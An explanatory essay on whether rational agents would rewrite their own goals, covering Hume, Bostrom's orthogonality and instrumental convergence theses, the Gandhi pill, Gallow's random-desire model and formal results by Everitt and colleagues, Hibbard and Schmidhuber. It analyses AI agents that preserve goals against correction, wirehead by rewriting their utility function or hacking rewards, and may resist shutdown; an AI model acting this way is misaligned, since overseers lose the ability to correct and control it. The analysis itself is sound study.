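# Would a rational agent change its own goals, and how would it weigh them against the goals of others?

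## The two questions and the terms they need

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and prefers. An agent is anything that can weigh options and act on one of them, such as a person, or perhaps a firm or a computer program. Decision theorists usually take the agent's preferences as given and work out which choices fit them. This approach leaves out two complications. An agent may be able to change its own preferences, as a program could by editing its own code. It also usually shares the world with others, whose preferences differ from its own.

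Each complication raises a question. Would a rational agent that was free to rewrite its most basic goals do so? And would it put those goals ahead of other agents' goals, or would it count theirs too, perhaps equally? Philosophers and economists have argued over versions of both questions. AI researchers also have a practical interest in them, because the designers of a capable program want to know whether it would keep pursuing the goals they built it to pursue. Writers on these questions often disagree because they mean different things by "goal", "utility" and above all "rational".

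### Utility functions

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent what an agent prefers and how strongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who can go on holiday to Amsterdam, Bangkok or Cardiff. She likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, but we can't tell from this order whether she likes Bangkok almost as much as Cardiff or only slightly more than Amsterdam. We can find out by offering her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery ticket that yields Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise. She will take the ticket if the chance of Cardiff is very high and Bangkok if it is very low, and at some probability in between she will not mind which she gets. If that probability is 3/4, and we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, the ticket's expected utility (the sum of each prize's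 utility multiplied by its probability) is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. Bangkok's utility is also 3/4, because she likes it exactly as much as the ticket.

The choice of 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff was arbitrary. If we instead put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok comes out at 4, again three quarters of the way up. If u is the old function and u′ the new one, then u′ = 4u + 1, and both fit the same choices. In general, multiplying a utility function by any positive number and adding any number doesn't change the preferences it represents, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the temperature. The ratios between differences also stay the same, so Bangkok's lead over Amsterdam is three quarters of Cardiff's on either scale. But because the zero and the unit are conventions, two travellers' numbers share no common scale, and nobody can tell from the numbers alone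 which of them would gain more from a trip to Cardiff.

The method needs preferences that hang together. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who developed it in the 1940s after an earlier suggestion by Frank Ramsey, proved that four conditions suffice. *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), a primer that the forum user crazy88 co-wrote, sets them out:

- The agent can compare any two options (completeness).
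- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity).
- If it prefers A to B, it still does so when both come bundled with the same chance of some third thing (independence).
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good for it as B (continuity).

An agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Philosophers doubt several of them. For example, many deny that a rational agent must be able to compare every pair of options. All four concern the pattern of an agent's preferences rather than their content, so an agent that wants only to count grains of sand can satisfy them.

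Utility is therefore not money. Many people would take a million dollars for certain over an even chance of three million, although the gamble is worth more on average. This choice makes sense if they assign a utility of 0 to nothing, 1,000 to one million and 1,500 to three million, because the gamble's expected utility is then only 750. An outcome can also have high utility without being good for the agent. The traveller may put Cardiff first because her mother lives there and would like company, even though the traveller would have more fun in Bangkok. Someone could even rank every outcome by how a stranger fares in it, and would then maximise expected utility by spending their life serving that stranger.

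The second question is whether the fact that another agent wants something is by itself a reason for a rational agent to weigh that want, even when its own ranking gives the want little or no weight. This differs from asking whether rational agents are selfish. Even a complete altruist acts on her own utility function, and two altruists can clash if one cares most about animals and the other about people.

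### Means and ends

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve another goal. For the traveller, catching the 9.15 to the airport is an instrumental goal and her mother's happiness may be a terminal one. If the railway cancels the 9.15, she drops that goal and looks for a bus. Nobody finds this kind of change puzzling, so the first question concerns only terminal goals. With people, the line between the two kinds can be hard to draw. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) calls terminal goals "final goals" and suggests that people often let theirs drift because they do not know precisely what those goals are.

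An agent can do well or badly at pursuing its goals, and perhaps also at having the right ones. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) calls these means-rationality and ends-rationality. Means-rationality is taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever they are. Ends-rationality is choosing or revising one's ends in response to reasons. A guest in a burning hotel fails at means-rationality if he intends to live and knows that the window is his only way out, but sits on the sill singing happily until the flames reach him. (The example comes from the philosopher John Broome, via the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013).) Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather have agony next Tuesday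 than a mild headache on Wednesday. He can schedule his operations to suit this preference with perfect skill, so if he is irrational, the fault lies in what he wants.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that a desire cannot in itself be contrary to reason. He held that reasoning discovers truths, either about the relations between ideas or about causes and effects. A passion, which for him covers desires and emotions alike, does not represent anything, any more than thirst or a person's height does, so it cannot be true or false and cannot contradict reason. People may call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or when they choose means that will not achieve the end. Even then, Hume adds, the mistake lies in the judgement. He therefore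 claims that a man does not offend against reason if he prefers the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, or if he chooses his own ruin to spare a stranger some slight discomfort. On this view, an agent can use reasoning to find out how to get what it wants, but not to find out what to want. Philosophers call this position Humean, though some scholars think Hume himself went further and recognised no rational requirements on action at all, not even a requirement to take the means to one's ends.

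Hume's opponents hold that reasons bear on ends too. Immanuel Kant agreed that a rational person takes the means to her ends, but he thought that rationality also requires her to obey the moral law, whatever her ends are. Other philosophers hold that what an agent ought to pursue depends on what is worth pursuing. On this value-based view, it is not true that a madman who wants a nuclear war above all else ought to press the button, even if doing so would certainly start one. Ralph Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, defends a view of this kind, on which rational choices maximise expected goodness of a certain kind. He also argues that if preferences are what Humeans take them to be, even a fully rational agent's preferences need not meet the conditions that a utility function requires. The burning hotel example is another objection to Hume, since the singer believes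 nothing false and yet is plainly irrational. But it counts only against Hume's narrow conception of reason. One can accept the objection, add a requirement to take the means to one's ends, and still deny that reasoning could ever show one ultimate end to be better than another. Decision theorists mostly stay neutral on this question, asking whether preferences cohere but not whether they are appropriate.

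### The orthogonality thesis

In his orthogonality thesis, Bostrom claims that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. He therefore denies that a machine that reasoned well enough would have to discover which ends are worth having and adopt them. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which is close to means-rationality. A machine far more capable than any human could therefore have calculating ever more digits of pi as its only terminal goal.

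Bostrom allows for exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they liked.

Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate would support Bostrom's thesis, because it implies that no discovery a machine makes can by itself change what it wants. But the thesis does not depend on Hume. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them will be moved to act on them, a machine might plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp them, much as Parfit's Tuesday man may be irrational without being stupid.

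This defence works because Bostrom has defined intelligence narrowly. A critic could reply that no mind would in fact become so good at prediction and planning without acquiring moral understanding, and a definition cannot settle that. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, accordingly tests the framework against moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, and against the messiness of human motives. In any case, the thesis leaves the first question open, because a brilliant calculator of pi could exist and still not remain one if it had the choice.

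### Changing oneself

Self-modification is an action by which an agent changes its future utility function or its rule for choosing actions. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) calls that rule a policy. A policy specifies what the agent will do after any possible history of actions and observations. Ordinary learning is not self-modification in this sense. A program that improves with practice may respond differently to the same chess position next week, but only because its history is longer, not because its policy has changed.

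The definition covers both deliberate and accidental changes. A humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code modifies itself, and so does a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, may rewrite any part of its source code, including its utility function, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) quotes Schmidhuber as saying that the machine must first prove a rewrite of its utility function useful "according to the present utility function". This condition hints at why an agent might leave its goals alone.

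What changes when a utility function changes depends on what the function represents, and Wedgwood describes a split among decision theorists on this. Some think the function only redescribes how the agent ranks its prospects. Others think the strength of a preference is a real psychological fact, which the function's numbers measure. Some programs store a formula in memory that the rest of the code uses to score outcomes, and overwriting that formula is a definite event. Many programs have no such formula, so it is less clear what would count as a change in their goals.

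People have nothing quite like this. Everitt and colleagues point out that people could in principle alter the circuitry of their own brains, but they lack the knowledge and technology to make more than crude changes. The nearest everyday counterpart is probably someone who wants to become more compassionate, and who takes up habits and company that she expects will make her so. She is deliberately trying to change a terminal goal, but her method is slow and indirect, and it may not work.

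### What "rational" can mean

Suppose a woman wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Mixing the drink is rational in one common sense, because her intention coheres with her desire and her belief. But she has no reason to drink petrol, and some philosophers use "rational" for what an agent has reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality distinguishes these two senses. The second sense divides further into desire-based and value-based theories. Unlike the woman, the madman with the button makes no mistake about the facts. He ought to press it on a desire-based theory, under which agents ought to do whatever best satisfies their strongest present desires, but on a value-based theory it is false that he ought to.

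Decision theorists often use "rational" in a still weaker sense, meaning that an agent's preferences satisfy conditions like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Being rational in any of these senses is different from succeeding. In 1700 King Carl of Sweden attacked a Russian army about ten times the size of his own and won, because an unexpected blizzard blinded the Russians. *Decision Theory FAQ* still calls the attack irrational, as most historians do, because Carl had no good reason to expect to win.

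These differences matter for both questions. A writer who claims that rational agents keep their terminal goals usually has means-rationality in mind, while one who claims that a rational agent would abandon a worthless goal is speaking of ends-rationality, so both could be right about the same agent. Likewise, an agent that gives no weight to others' wishes may have coherent preferences and still, if Kant was right, act against reason.

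## Gandhi and the pill: the argument for keeping one's goals

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment to argue that an agent will normally want to keep the goals it has. In it, Gandhi does not want people to be murdered, and someone offers him a pill that he knows will make him want to kill. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an online reference entry, explains why he refuses. He expects that if he took the pill, he would want to murder people and would do it. More people would then die, which is bad according to the goals he has when he makes the choice.

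Gandhi refuses the pill because he wants fewer murders and the pill would cause more. He doesn't need a rule against altering himself, or any special attachment to his own character. The later Gandhi would presumably be glad to have taken it, but he would be glad about the killing, so this is no comfort to the present Gandhi.

Omohundro (2008) argued similarly in *The basic AI drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He called this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract it. Bostrom agrees with the underlying idea but dislikes the word because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, for example, without having a drive to do so. He uses the term "goal-content integrity" instead, and treats it as one case of his instrumental convergence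 thesis, which holds that a few instrumental goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His other examples include staying in existence and acquiring resources.

The argument for goal preservation runs as follows:

1. An agent chooses the action that it expects to do most for the terminal goals it has now.
2. If it changes those goals, its later choices will serve the new ones.
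3. Choices that serve the new goals will usually achieve less of the old ones.
4. So, judged by the goals the agent has now, changing them is usually worse than leaving them alone.
5. The agent therefore has an instrumental reason to keep its terminal goals, and to prevent anyone else from changing them.

Everitt and colleagues later proved a version of this for a precisely defined agent. However, *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that means-rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

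The argument only works for goals about what happens in the world, including what happens later. Suppose Gandhi cared only that what he is doing at this moment is not murder. He would not object to taking the pill, because swallowing a pill is not murder. The Gandhi in the original example objects because he also cares about the people he would kill later.

Bostrom thinks that for agents with goals of the right kind, preserving those goals is in a sense more basic than survival. People tend to see it the other way round, but he thinks this is because survival is usually one of our final goals. A program that can copy itself onto another computer has little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as some copy continues to pursue the goal. If the program survived with a different goal, its survival would not help achieve the old one.

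### Paperclips or thumbtacks

Arbital applies the same reasoning to a machine that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Suppose it has enough wire for, say, one million paperclips or five million thumbtacks. It can rewrite itself to want thumbtacks instead, and it works out what would happen if it did and if it didn't.

| Option | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Score by the paperclip goal | Score by the thumbtack goal |
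|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Adopt the thumbtack goal | 0 | 5,000,000 | 0 | 5,000,000 |

The machine is trying to bring about paperclips, not to get a high score on whatever goal it happens to have. The rewrite would bring about no paperclips, so the machine shouldn't switch, even though it could get five million points afterwards and only one million now. Comparing the two scores is also meaningless, because, like the two travellers' utilities, they share no common scale.

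A compromise might be no better. If the machine rewrote itself to value a thumbtack as much as a paperclip, it would turn all its wire into thumbtacks, because the wire for one paperclip makes five thumbtacks. By its present goal, this is as bad as rewriting itself to value only thumbtacks.

The same arithmetic can favour a change. If a thumbtack enthusiast credibly promised the machine two million finished paperclips in return for the rewrite, it should accept, since it would otherwise make only one million. Or suppose a software upgrade would double its paperclip output but might corrupt its goal, turning it into a thumbtack maker. If the chance of corruption is p, the upgrade yields (1 − p) × 2,000,000 paperclips on average, which is more than one million whenever p is below one half. The machine would look for a safer upgrade first, but if it couldn't find one, it would accept a 40% risk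 of losing its only goal. The argument therefore gives an agent a reason to keep its goals, but other reasons can outweigh it.

### The exceptions

Omohundro discusses exceptional systems that will want to modify their utility functions, and Bostrom lists several factors that could lead an agent to do so. The agent may have preferences about its own goals, or storing part of its utility function may take too many resources. Other agents may be able to see its goals and judge it by them, or may have preferences about what its goals should be.

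Bostrom's example of a preference about one's own goals is an agent whose final goal is to become an agent motivated by compassion. Step 3 of the argument fails for this agent because it can't achieve its goal without changing its motives. Steps 1 and 2 still hold, because its present goal is its reason for making the change.

Bostrom also discusses someone who decides to have a child. She may not particularly like children, yet predict that she will come to value this child for its own sake. She may want to become a person who cares about someone in that way, which would make her case like the one about compassion. Or she may want the experiences and social role of a parent and accept the change in her goals as a consequence, which would make her more like the paperclip maker who takes the two million paperclips. People may also change some of their final goals because those goals conflict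 with one another.

Storage space matters when an agent has a complicated utility function and limited memory. Suppose an underwater probe maps the seabed, and its utility function includes a long section on how to treat shipwrecks. Deleting this section would free enough memory for extra maps worth 3 units of utility, but without it the probe would blunder if it met a wreck and lose 500 units. If the chance of meeting a wreck is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 0.5 units, so the probe should delete the section. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is 5 units, so it should keep it. Bostrom weighs the storage a section needs against the chance that it will ever make a difference, but the size of that difference also matters, so an agent should think hard before deleting instructions for a rare catastrophe.

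### A million dollars a pill

Gandhi's original pill works all at once, and he can see exactly what it will do to him. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander supposes that Gandhi would refuse that pill even for $1 million, but someone then offers him $1 million for a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by only 1%. With 99% of his reluctance left, Gandhi would still be very unlikely to kill anyone, and he could give the money to charity and perhaps save some lives. He accepts, and then gets the same offer again.

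Perhaps Gandhi decides, after careful thought, that he can safely go down to 95% and collect $5 million. He takes five pills. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has only 95% of the original reluctance, and he doesn't see why 90% would be a disaster. Alexander supposes that every Gandhi along the way is comfortable with going five points below his own level, but no further. So the Gandhi at 95% takes five more pills, the Gandhi at 90% takes another five, and in the end he is killing everyone he meets in the streets of Delhi.

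Each of these Gandhis follows step 1, since each decides by the goals he has at the time. Yet the first Gandhi would have rejected the final result. The argument for goal preservation gives him a reason to refuse a single large change, but here each change looks small to the man who makes it.

If the first Gandhi can foresee all this, it might seem that he should refuse even the first pill. Alexander finds this odd too, because Gandhi would be turning down an almost free million dollars. His solution is for Gandhi to commit to a limit before he starts. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he doesn't trust the oath, he could give the things he values most to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls this a Schelling fence, after the Schelling point, which he describes as an arbitrary point that takes on special value as a dividing line.

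Once Gandhi is at 95%, he would like to break the agreement and set a new fence at 90%. The threat to his possessions can stop him because the pills weaken only his reluctance to kill, so he still cares about his property as much as before. A threat that relied on his horror of violence would become less effective with each pill.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes two views of how a rational agent should plan. Some decision theorists think it should be "sophisticated", meaning it should predict what its later selves will choose, take those choices as fixed, and do the best it can now. Others think it should be "resolute", meaning it should pick the best overall plan and stick to it, even if it would later prefer to do something else. A resolute Gandhi takes five pills and stops. Gallow points out that an agent that can bind its future self, as Ulysses did when he had himself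 tied to the mast, will behave just like a resolute one. Alexander's oath and the arrangement with the friend are both attempts to bind a future self.

Whether a sophisticated Gandhi should take the first pill depends on how far ahead his successors look. If they look only at their own next five pills, he should refuse it. But suppose every Gandhi is sophisticated and wants as much money as he can get without ending up more than five points below his present level. We can then work upwards from the bottom. A Gandhi at 5% will go down to 0%. A Gandhi at 6% knows that another pill would lead to 0%, six points below him, so he refuses it. Any Gandhi between 7% and 11% can continue, because he knows he will stop at 6%. A Gandhi at 12% would also fall six points if he continued, so he stops. The stopping points are the multiples of six, including 96%. The first Gandhi can therefore take four pills,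 collect $4 million and stop without any oath.

So Gandhi slides to 0% only if he is somewhat short-sighted and his goals change. Foresight is harder to rely on than a fence at a memorable number, though, because it requires every Gandhi to know where the bottom is and exactly how his successors will reason. If the Gandhi at 96% miscounted and took one more pill, the next stopping point would be 90%.

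Alexander thinks people face the same problem without any pills. He sits down one evening to play a computer game, intending to stop at midnight. At midnight he values the next ten minutes very highly and hardly distinguishes between later times, so he decides to play until 12:10. At 12:10 he reasons the same way, and he is still playing at sunrise. The passing of time changes his preferences, as the pills change Gandhi's. He recommends treating the choice at midnight as one between stopping now and probably playing all night.

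### Randomly chosen desires

Gallow asks how often an agent would choose to keep its goals if we knew nothing about what they were. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and represents her desires by a utility function over every way the world might turn out. He treats the utilities as random, and assumes that they all have the same expected value, that each is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it, and that they are independent of one another.

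Gallow proves that random desires produce no bias in a one-off choice between two acts, because they are exactly as likely to make the first act more rational as the second. A bias appears when one choice leads to another. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, A and B, or adopt new desires that will certainly lead her to choose A.

If she cares only about which prize she gets, she never has a reason to change her desires. Half the time she prefers A, which she gets whatever she does. The other half of the time she prefers B, which she gets only if she keeps her desires.

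Sia might also care about whether her desires change, for instance because she would enjoy being different. She could then keep her desires and get A, keep them and get B, or change them and get A. She will change them only if she values the third outcome most. Gallow shows that she is more than 50% likely to keep her desires. He gives no exact figure, but if the values she places on the three outcomes all come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so she keeps her desires two times in three. With ten prizes instead of two, she keeps them ten times in eleven.

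The bias arises because keeping her desires leaves Sia with several options, while changing them leaves her with one. Gallow finds that, for the same reason, she will tend to favour any choice that gives her more choices later. This makes his result narrower than the Omohundro–Bostrom argument, which compares how well an agent's present and future goals would serve the present ones. But it also means the bias should appear in many other decisions, and Gallow calls goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

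Gallow finds no such bias towards the other items, such as resources and cognitive enhancement. A commenter on his draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, disputed this, arguing that even if any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one, nearly all of the best plans might begin with the same step, such as improving one's technology. The objection seems right as far as it goes. In the choice between A and B, for example, all three plans have an equal chance of being best, but two of them begin with Sia keeping her desires. Gallow had already replied to an earlier version of the objection that Sia may be biased towards steps that open up more plans, but also against plans that leave more to chance. He did not know which bias would be stronger in the commenter's example.

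Even for goal preservation, the result is far from a prediction, because it depends on the decision Sia faces, and Gallow knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions she might face. He gives an example in which she should change her goals. Sia wants only to push the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pushing it makes her want only to push the right one, and pushing the right one makes her want only to push the left one. Over ten pushes she can alternate and push the left button five times. To keep her present goal throughout, she would have to push the right button every time and never push the left one.

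Gallow also warns against inferring "likely" from "more likely". If someone asks him to pick a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people favour round numbers, but he is very unlikely to pick either. The warning matters less when Sia has only two options and favours one of them two times in three than when protecting her goals is one of many things she could do with her time. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Similarly, a paperclip maker might be better off with perfectly secure goals and still not use half its wire to build a vault to protect them.

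Finally, nobody would choose Sia's desires at random. Gallow assumes random desires for the sake of argument, but grants that if engineers trained her for a particular task, she might well be more likely to want to do that task than any of the other things she could want. Real desires also tend to come in patterns. Someone who likes one sunny beach will probably like the next one too, but the model rules out such patterns by treating each desire as independent of the others. Predicting whether a particular machine would keep its goals requires knowing what those goals are and what it would gain by changing them.

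## A chess program that can rewrite its own score: the formal models

Whether a machine keeps its goals also depends on how it calculates what it would gain by changing them. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a generally intelligent program that plays chess through a text interface. After typing each move, it receives a description of the game and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its utility function is the latest reward. The designer expects it to look for good chess moves, but the program discovers a bug in the interface that also lets it type a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. It would then get a perfect score whatever happened on the board, as long as nobody changed the function back.

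The reasoning that keeps Gandhi from taking the pill implies that the program should leave the command alone. Everitt and colleagues find that only some of the agents they study would do so, although all of them maximise expected utility in some sense.

### Three ways to value the future

In the model, the agent acts at each step and its environment returns a percept, which is whatever the agent observes. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A utility function gives each history a number between 0 and 1, and the agent adds these numbers up over time, multiplying by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a utility of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 the step after that. An agent that got 1 at every step forever would have a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest possible with this discount factor.

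Every action in the model has two parts. One part affects the world, as a chess move does, and the other picks the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. To leave itself alone, the agent picks the function it already has. (In a second version of the model, the agent picks its next policy directly, and most of the results are the same.)

Let u₁ be the agent's utility function at the first step, uₖ its function at step k, and hₖ the history up to the end of step k. E stands for the expected value, and each sum runs over all the steps k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Everitt and colleagues define three agents by how they value a plan at the first step:

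- The hedonistic agent uses E[Σ γᵏ⁻¹ uₖ₊₁(hₖ)]. It judges each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
- The ignorant agent uses E[Σ γᵏ⁻¹ u₁(hₖ)]. It judges the future by its present utility function, and works out the probabilities as if its present policy would go on choosing its actions whatever it did to itself.
- The realistic agent also uses E[Σ γᵏ⁻¹ u₁(hₖ)], but works out the probabilities on the assumption that its future actions will come from whatever policy it has by then.

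Suppose good play earns the chess program 0.5 a move on average and careless play earns 0.01. If it types the command, it will have no reason to play well afterwards, so suppose it plays carelessly. Counting from the move after it types the command, a steady utility per move is worth ten times that amount in total.

| Agent | Value of rewriting | Value of not rewriting | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
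| Hedonistic | 1 × 10 = 10 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | Types the command |
| Ignorant | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | Doesn't mind either way |
| Realistic | 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | Leaves the command alone |

The ignorant program wrongly predicts that it will keep playing well after the rewrite, because it overlooks how the rewrite will affect its play. The hedonistic program correctly predicts that the rewrite will give it a perfect score, which is its goal.

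One could object that the hedonistic program never changes its terminal goal, because that goal has always been a high reading and overwriting the function is just an efficient way to get one. This seems a fair description of how it behaves, but it doesn't help the designer, who wanted a program that tries to win at chess.

### The three theorems

Everitt and colleagues prove that these results don't depend on the details of the chess example. Their Theorem 14 states that a hedonistic agent acts optimally if it always chooses the utility function that returns 1, whatever it does in the world. No utility can be higher than 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and this one is worth exactly that. After the rewrite, the agent might care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop, or it might not care whether anyone shut it down.

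According to Theorem 15, an ignorant agent gives the same value to any two plans that differ only in how they modify the agent, because its calculation doesn't depend on the modification. It may therefore damage itself by accident. Designers typically build ignorant agents when they think of an agent as outside its world and unable to affect itself.

Theorem 16 formalizes the argument for goal preservation. If a realistic agent starts with a policy that is optimal by u₁, then at every later step, the action it takes under its current policy is worth exactly as much, by u₁, as the action it would have taken under its first policy. The proof is by induction. Each action includes the choice of the agent's next policy. If that policy would lead to a worse action than the original policy after some possible percept, choosing it would lower the agent's expected utility, because the agent gives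 every possible percept a nonzero probability. An agent that acts optimally now therefore won't choose such a policy, so it will also act optimally at the next step, and the same reasoning applies to every step after that.

The theorem doesn't rule out all self-modification. A realistic chess program might replace its code with a faster version that plays the same moves. It might even adopt a policy that would blunder in positions it is sure it will never reach.

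Everitt and colleagues rely on several assumptions:

- The agent's utility depends on what it does and observes, and not on whether it has modified itself.
- What it observes doesn't depend on its modifications either, so an opponent can't read its utility function and respond to it.
- It can make any modification at any time, and knows what each one would do.
- It always finds the best action.
- Nobody else changes its utility function.

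Two of Bostrom's exceptions fall outside the theorem because they break its assumptions. An agent that wants to become compassionate breaks the first, and one whose goals others can see breaks the second. Everitt and colleagues also grant that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since the formula measures performance by the original utility function. The theorem is still useful because it identifies what an agent needs to preserve its goals. The agent must foresee how a modification would change its behaviour and judge the result by its current goals.

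### The angel who reorders your preferences

In one puzzle, small enough to solve by hand, you prefer A to C and C to B. You can take C now, or turn it down and choose between A and B later. If you turn it down, an angel will change your preferences before the second choice, so that you prefer B to C and C to A. Should you take C now?

Suppose you value A at 1, B at 0 and C at 0.6. After the angel's visit, you will value A at 0, B at 1 and C still at 0.6. If you are hedonistic, you expect to choose B later and value it at 1, so you turn C down. If you are ignorant, you also turn C down, because you expect to choose A, but you end up choosing B, the outcome you originally liked least. If you are realistic, you foresee that you will choose B, but you value it at 0, so you take C.

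The ignorant agent was indifferent to the chess command, which offered only a rewrite. Here it prefers the option that changes its goals, because that option also gives it a chance to choose A, which it wrongly thinks it will take.

Whether you should turn C down depends on how likely the angel is to appear. If the probability is p, turning C down gives you A with probability 1 − p and B otherwise, which is worth 1 − p to you now. This is more than 0.6 whenever p is below 0.4. You might also find a way to bind yourself, for example by having a friend pick A for you at the second choice. Then you should turn C down even if the angel is certain to come.

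Some people find it natural to turn C down, and a version with snacks makes this more tempting. In it, you like apples best, then chocolate, then bananas. You can have chocolate, or you can take a pill that reverses your tastes and then choose between an apple and a banana. Taking the pill and eating the banana seems sensible. But if you want to enjoy your snack, the pill changes only which food you enjoy. Your utility function is about enjoyment both before and after the pill, so a realistic agent would take the pill too.

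Some changes of preference, like the one Gandhi's pill would cause, alter the aim itself and not just the means of achieving it. If we insisted that all Gandhi ever wanted was to have his preferences satisfied, whatever they were, we would be describing a hedonistic agent.

### Hibbard's proposition and the Gödel machine

A realistic chess program won't rewrite its utility function, but its utility is the latest reward, so it might hack the chessboard software to send it a reward of 1 after every move. Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't cover this.

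Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations, and argued that an agent that maximises observed reward would use it. To prevent this, Hibbard suggests in *Model-based Utility Functions* that utility be calculated from the agent's model of the world instead of directly from its observations. In one of his examples, the agent can see a switch that takes a random setting once every four steps and otherwise stays as it is. The agent earns 1 whenever its previous action matches the switch's present setting. If it keeps watching, it can predict the switch on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages 0.875. If it turns on the delusion box, it can no longer see the switch and its average falls to 0.5, so it leaves the box off. Hibbard gives examples rather than a general proof, and he notes that in a fully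 predictable world the agent would eventually have no need to keep watching.

Hibbard's Proposition 4 implies that such an agent would not rewrite its utility function so that it then wanted to deceive itself. He assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Under these assumptions, the agent never changes its policy. At each step it already picks the best combination of action and next policy, so if another policy were strictly better by its present standards, its current policy would not have been optimal.

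Hibbard thinks it reasonable to require a strict improvement, because there is little point in an agent modifying itself for nothing. But his result depends largely on this requirement. An ignorant agent is indifferent between changing and staying the same, so it would also stay the same if it broke every tie in favour of doing so. As Everitt and colleagues put it, Hibbard shows that there is an optimal policy that never modifies itself. Their Theorem 16 shows that all of a realistic agent's optimal policies are harmless, however it breaks ties. For a designer who wants to rule out harm, this is a better guarantee than knowing that one safe policy exists.

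Hibbard adds that his result doesn't stop an agent from improving its beliefs. The agent can't use its current world model to show in advance that a different model would predict better, but it can check both against its past observations. It has no comparable way to check a utility function, so Hibbard has it use its current function to judge the expected consequences of changing its goals.

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Schmidhuber explains how the Gödel machine finds the proof it needs before it may rewrite itself. One part of the program deals with the environment while the other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the utility function and the program's own code. The proof must show that switching to a particular new program would bring higher utility than keeping the old one. Since the old program would continue searching for other rewrites,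 the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting for a different rewrite. It must also account for later rewrites, which prevents the machine from making a change that looks good at first but leads to destructive ones.

To type the chess command, the machine would first have to prove that doing so would produce more utility under its current function. With the numbers above this is false, so the machine could not prove it unless its axioms were false or inconsistent. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version that may rewrite itself once it proves that the change will not make things worse. The strict version matches Hibbard's rule for breaking ties, and the relaxed one is closer to Theorem 16 because it allows changes that make no difference.

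Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of this kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Because the machine needs a proof before it rewrites itself, it must pass up some rewrites that would help. But it can keep its goal while changing almost everything else. If repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible, brings the most reward, the machine may delete most of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs.

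### Goals that accept correction

A realistic agent protects whatever utility function it starts with, even a mistaken one. Suppose the designers of the chess program accidentally reward it for capturing pieces instead of winning. It expects to score 0.5 a move by capturing pieces, but only 0.2 if they correct the mistake and it starts to play properly. The correction would reduce its total from 5 to 2 under its present utility function, so the program has a reason to prevent it. Everitt and colleagues list two related problems. An agent that learns its goal by updating its utility function may prefer to stop learning. And if its designers make it try unfamiliar actions to learn more about the world, it may switch off this exploration, because exploring usually lowers its expected utility.

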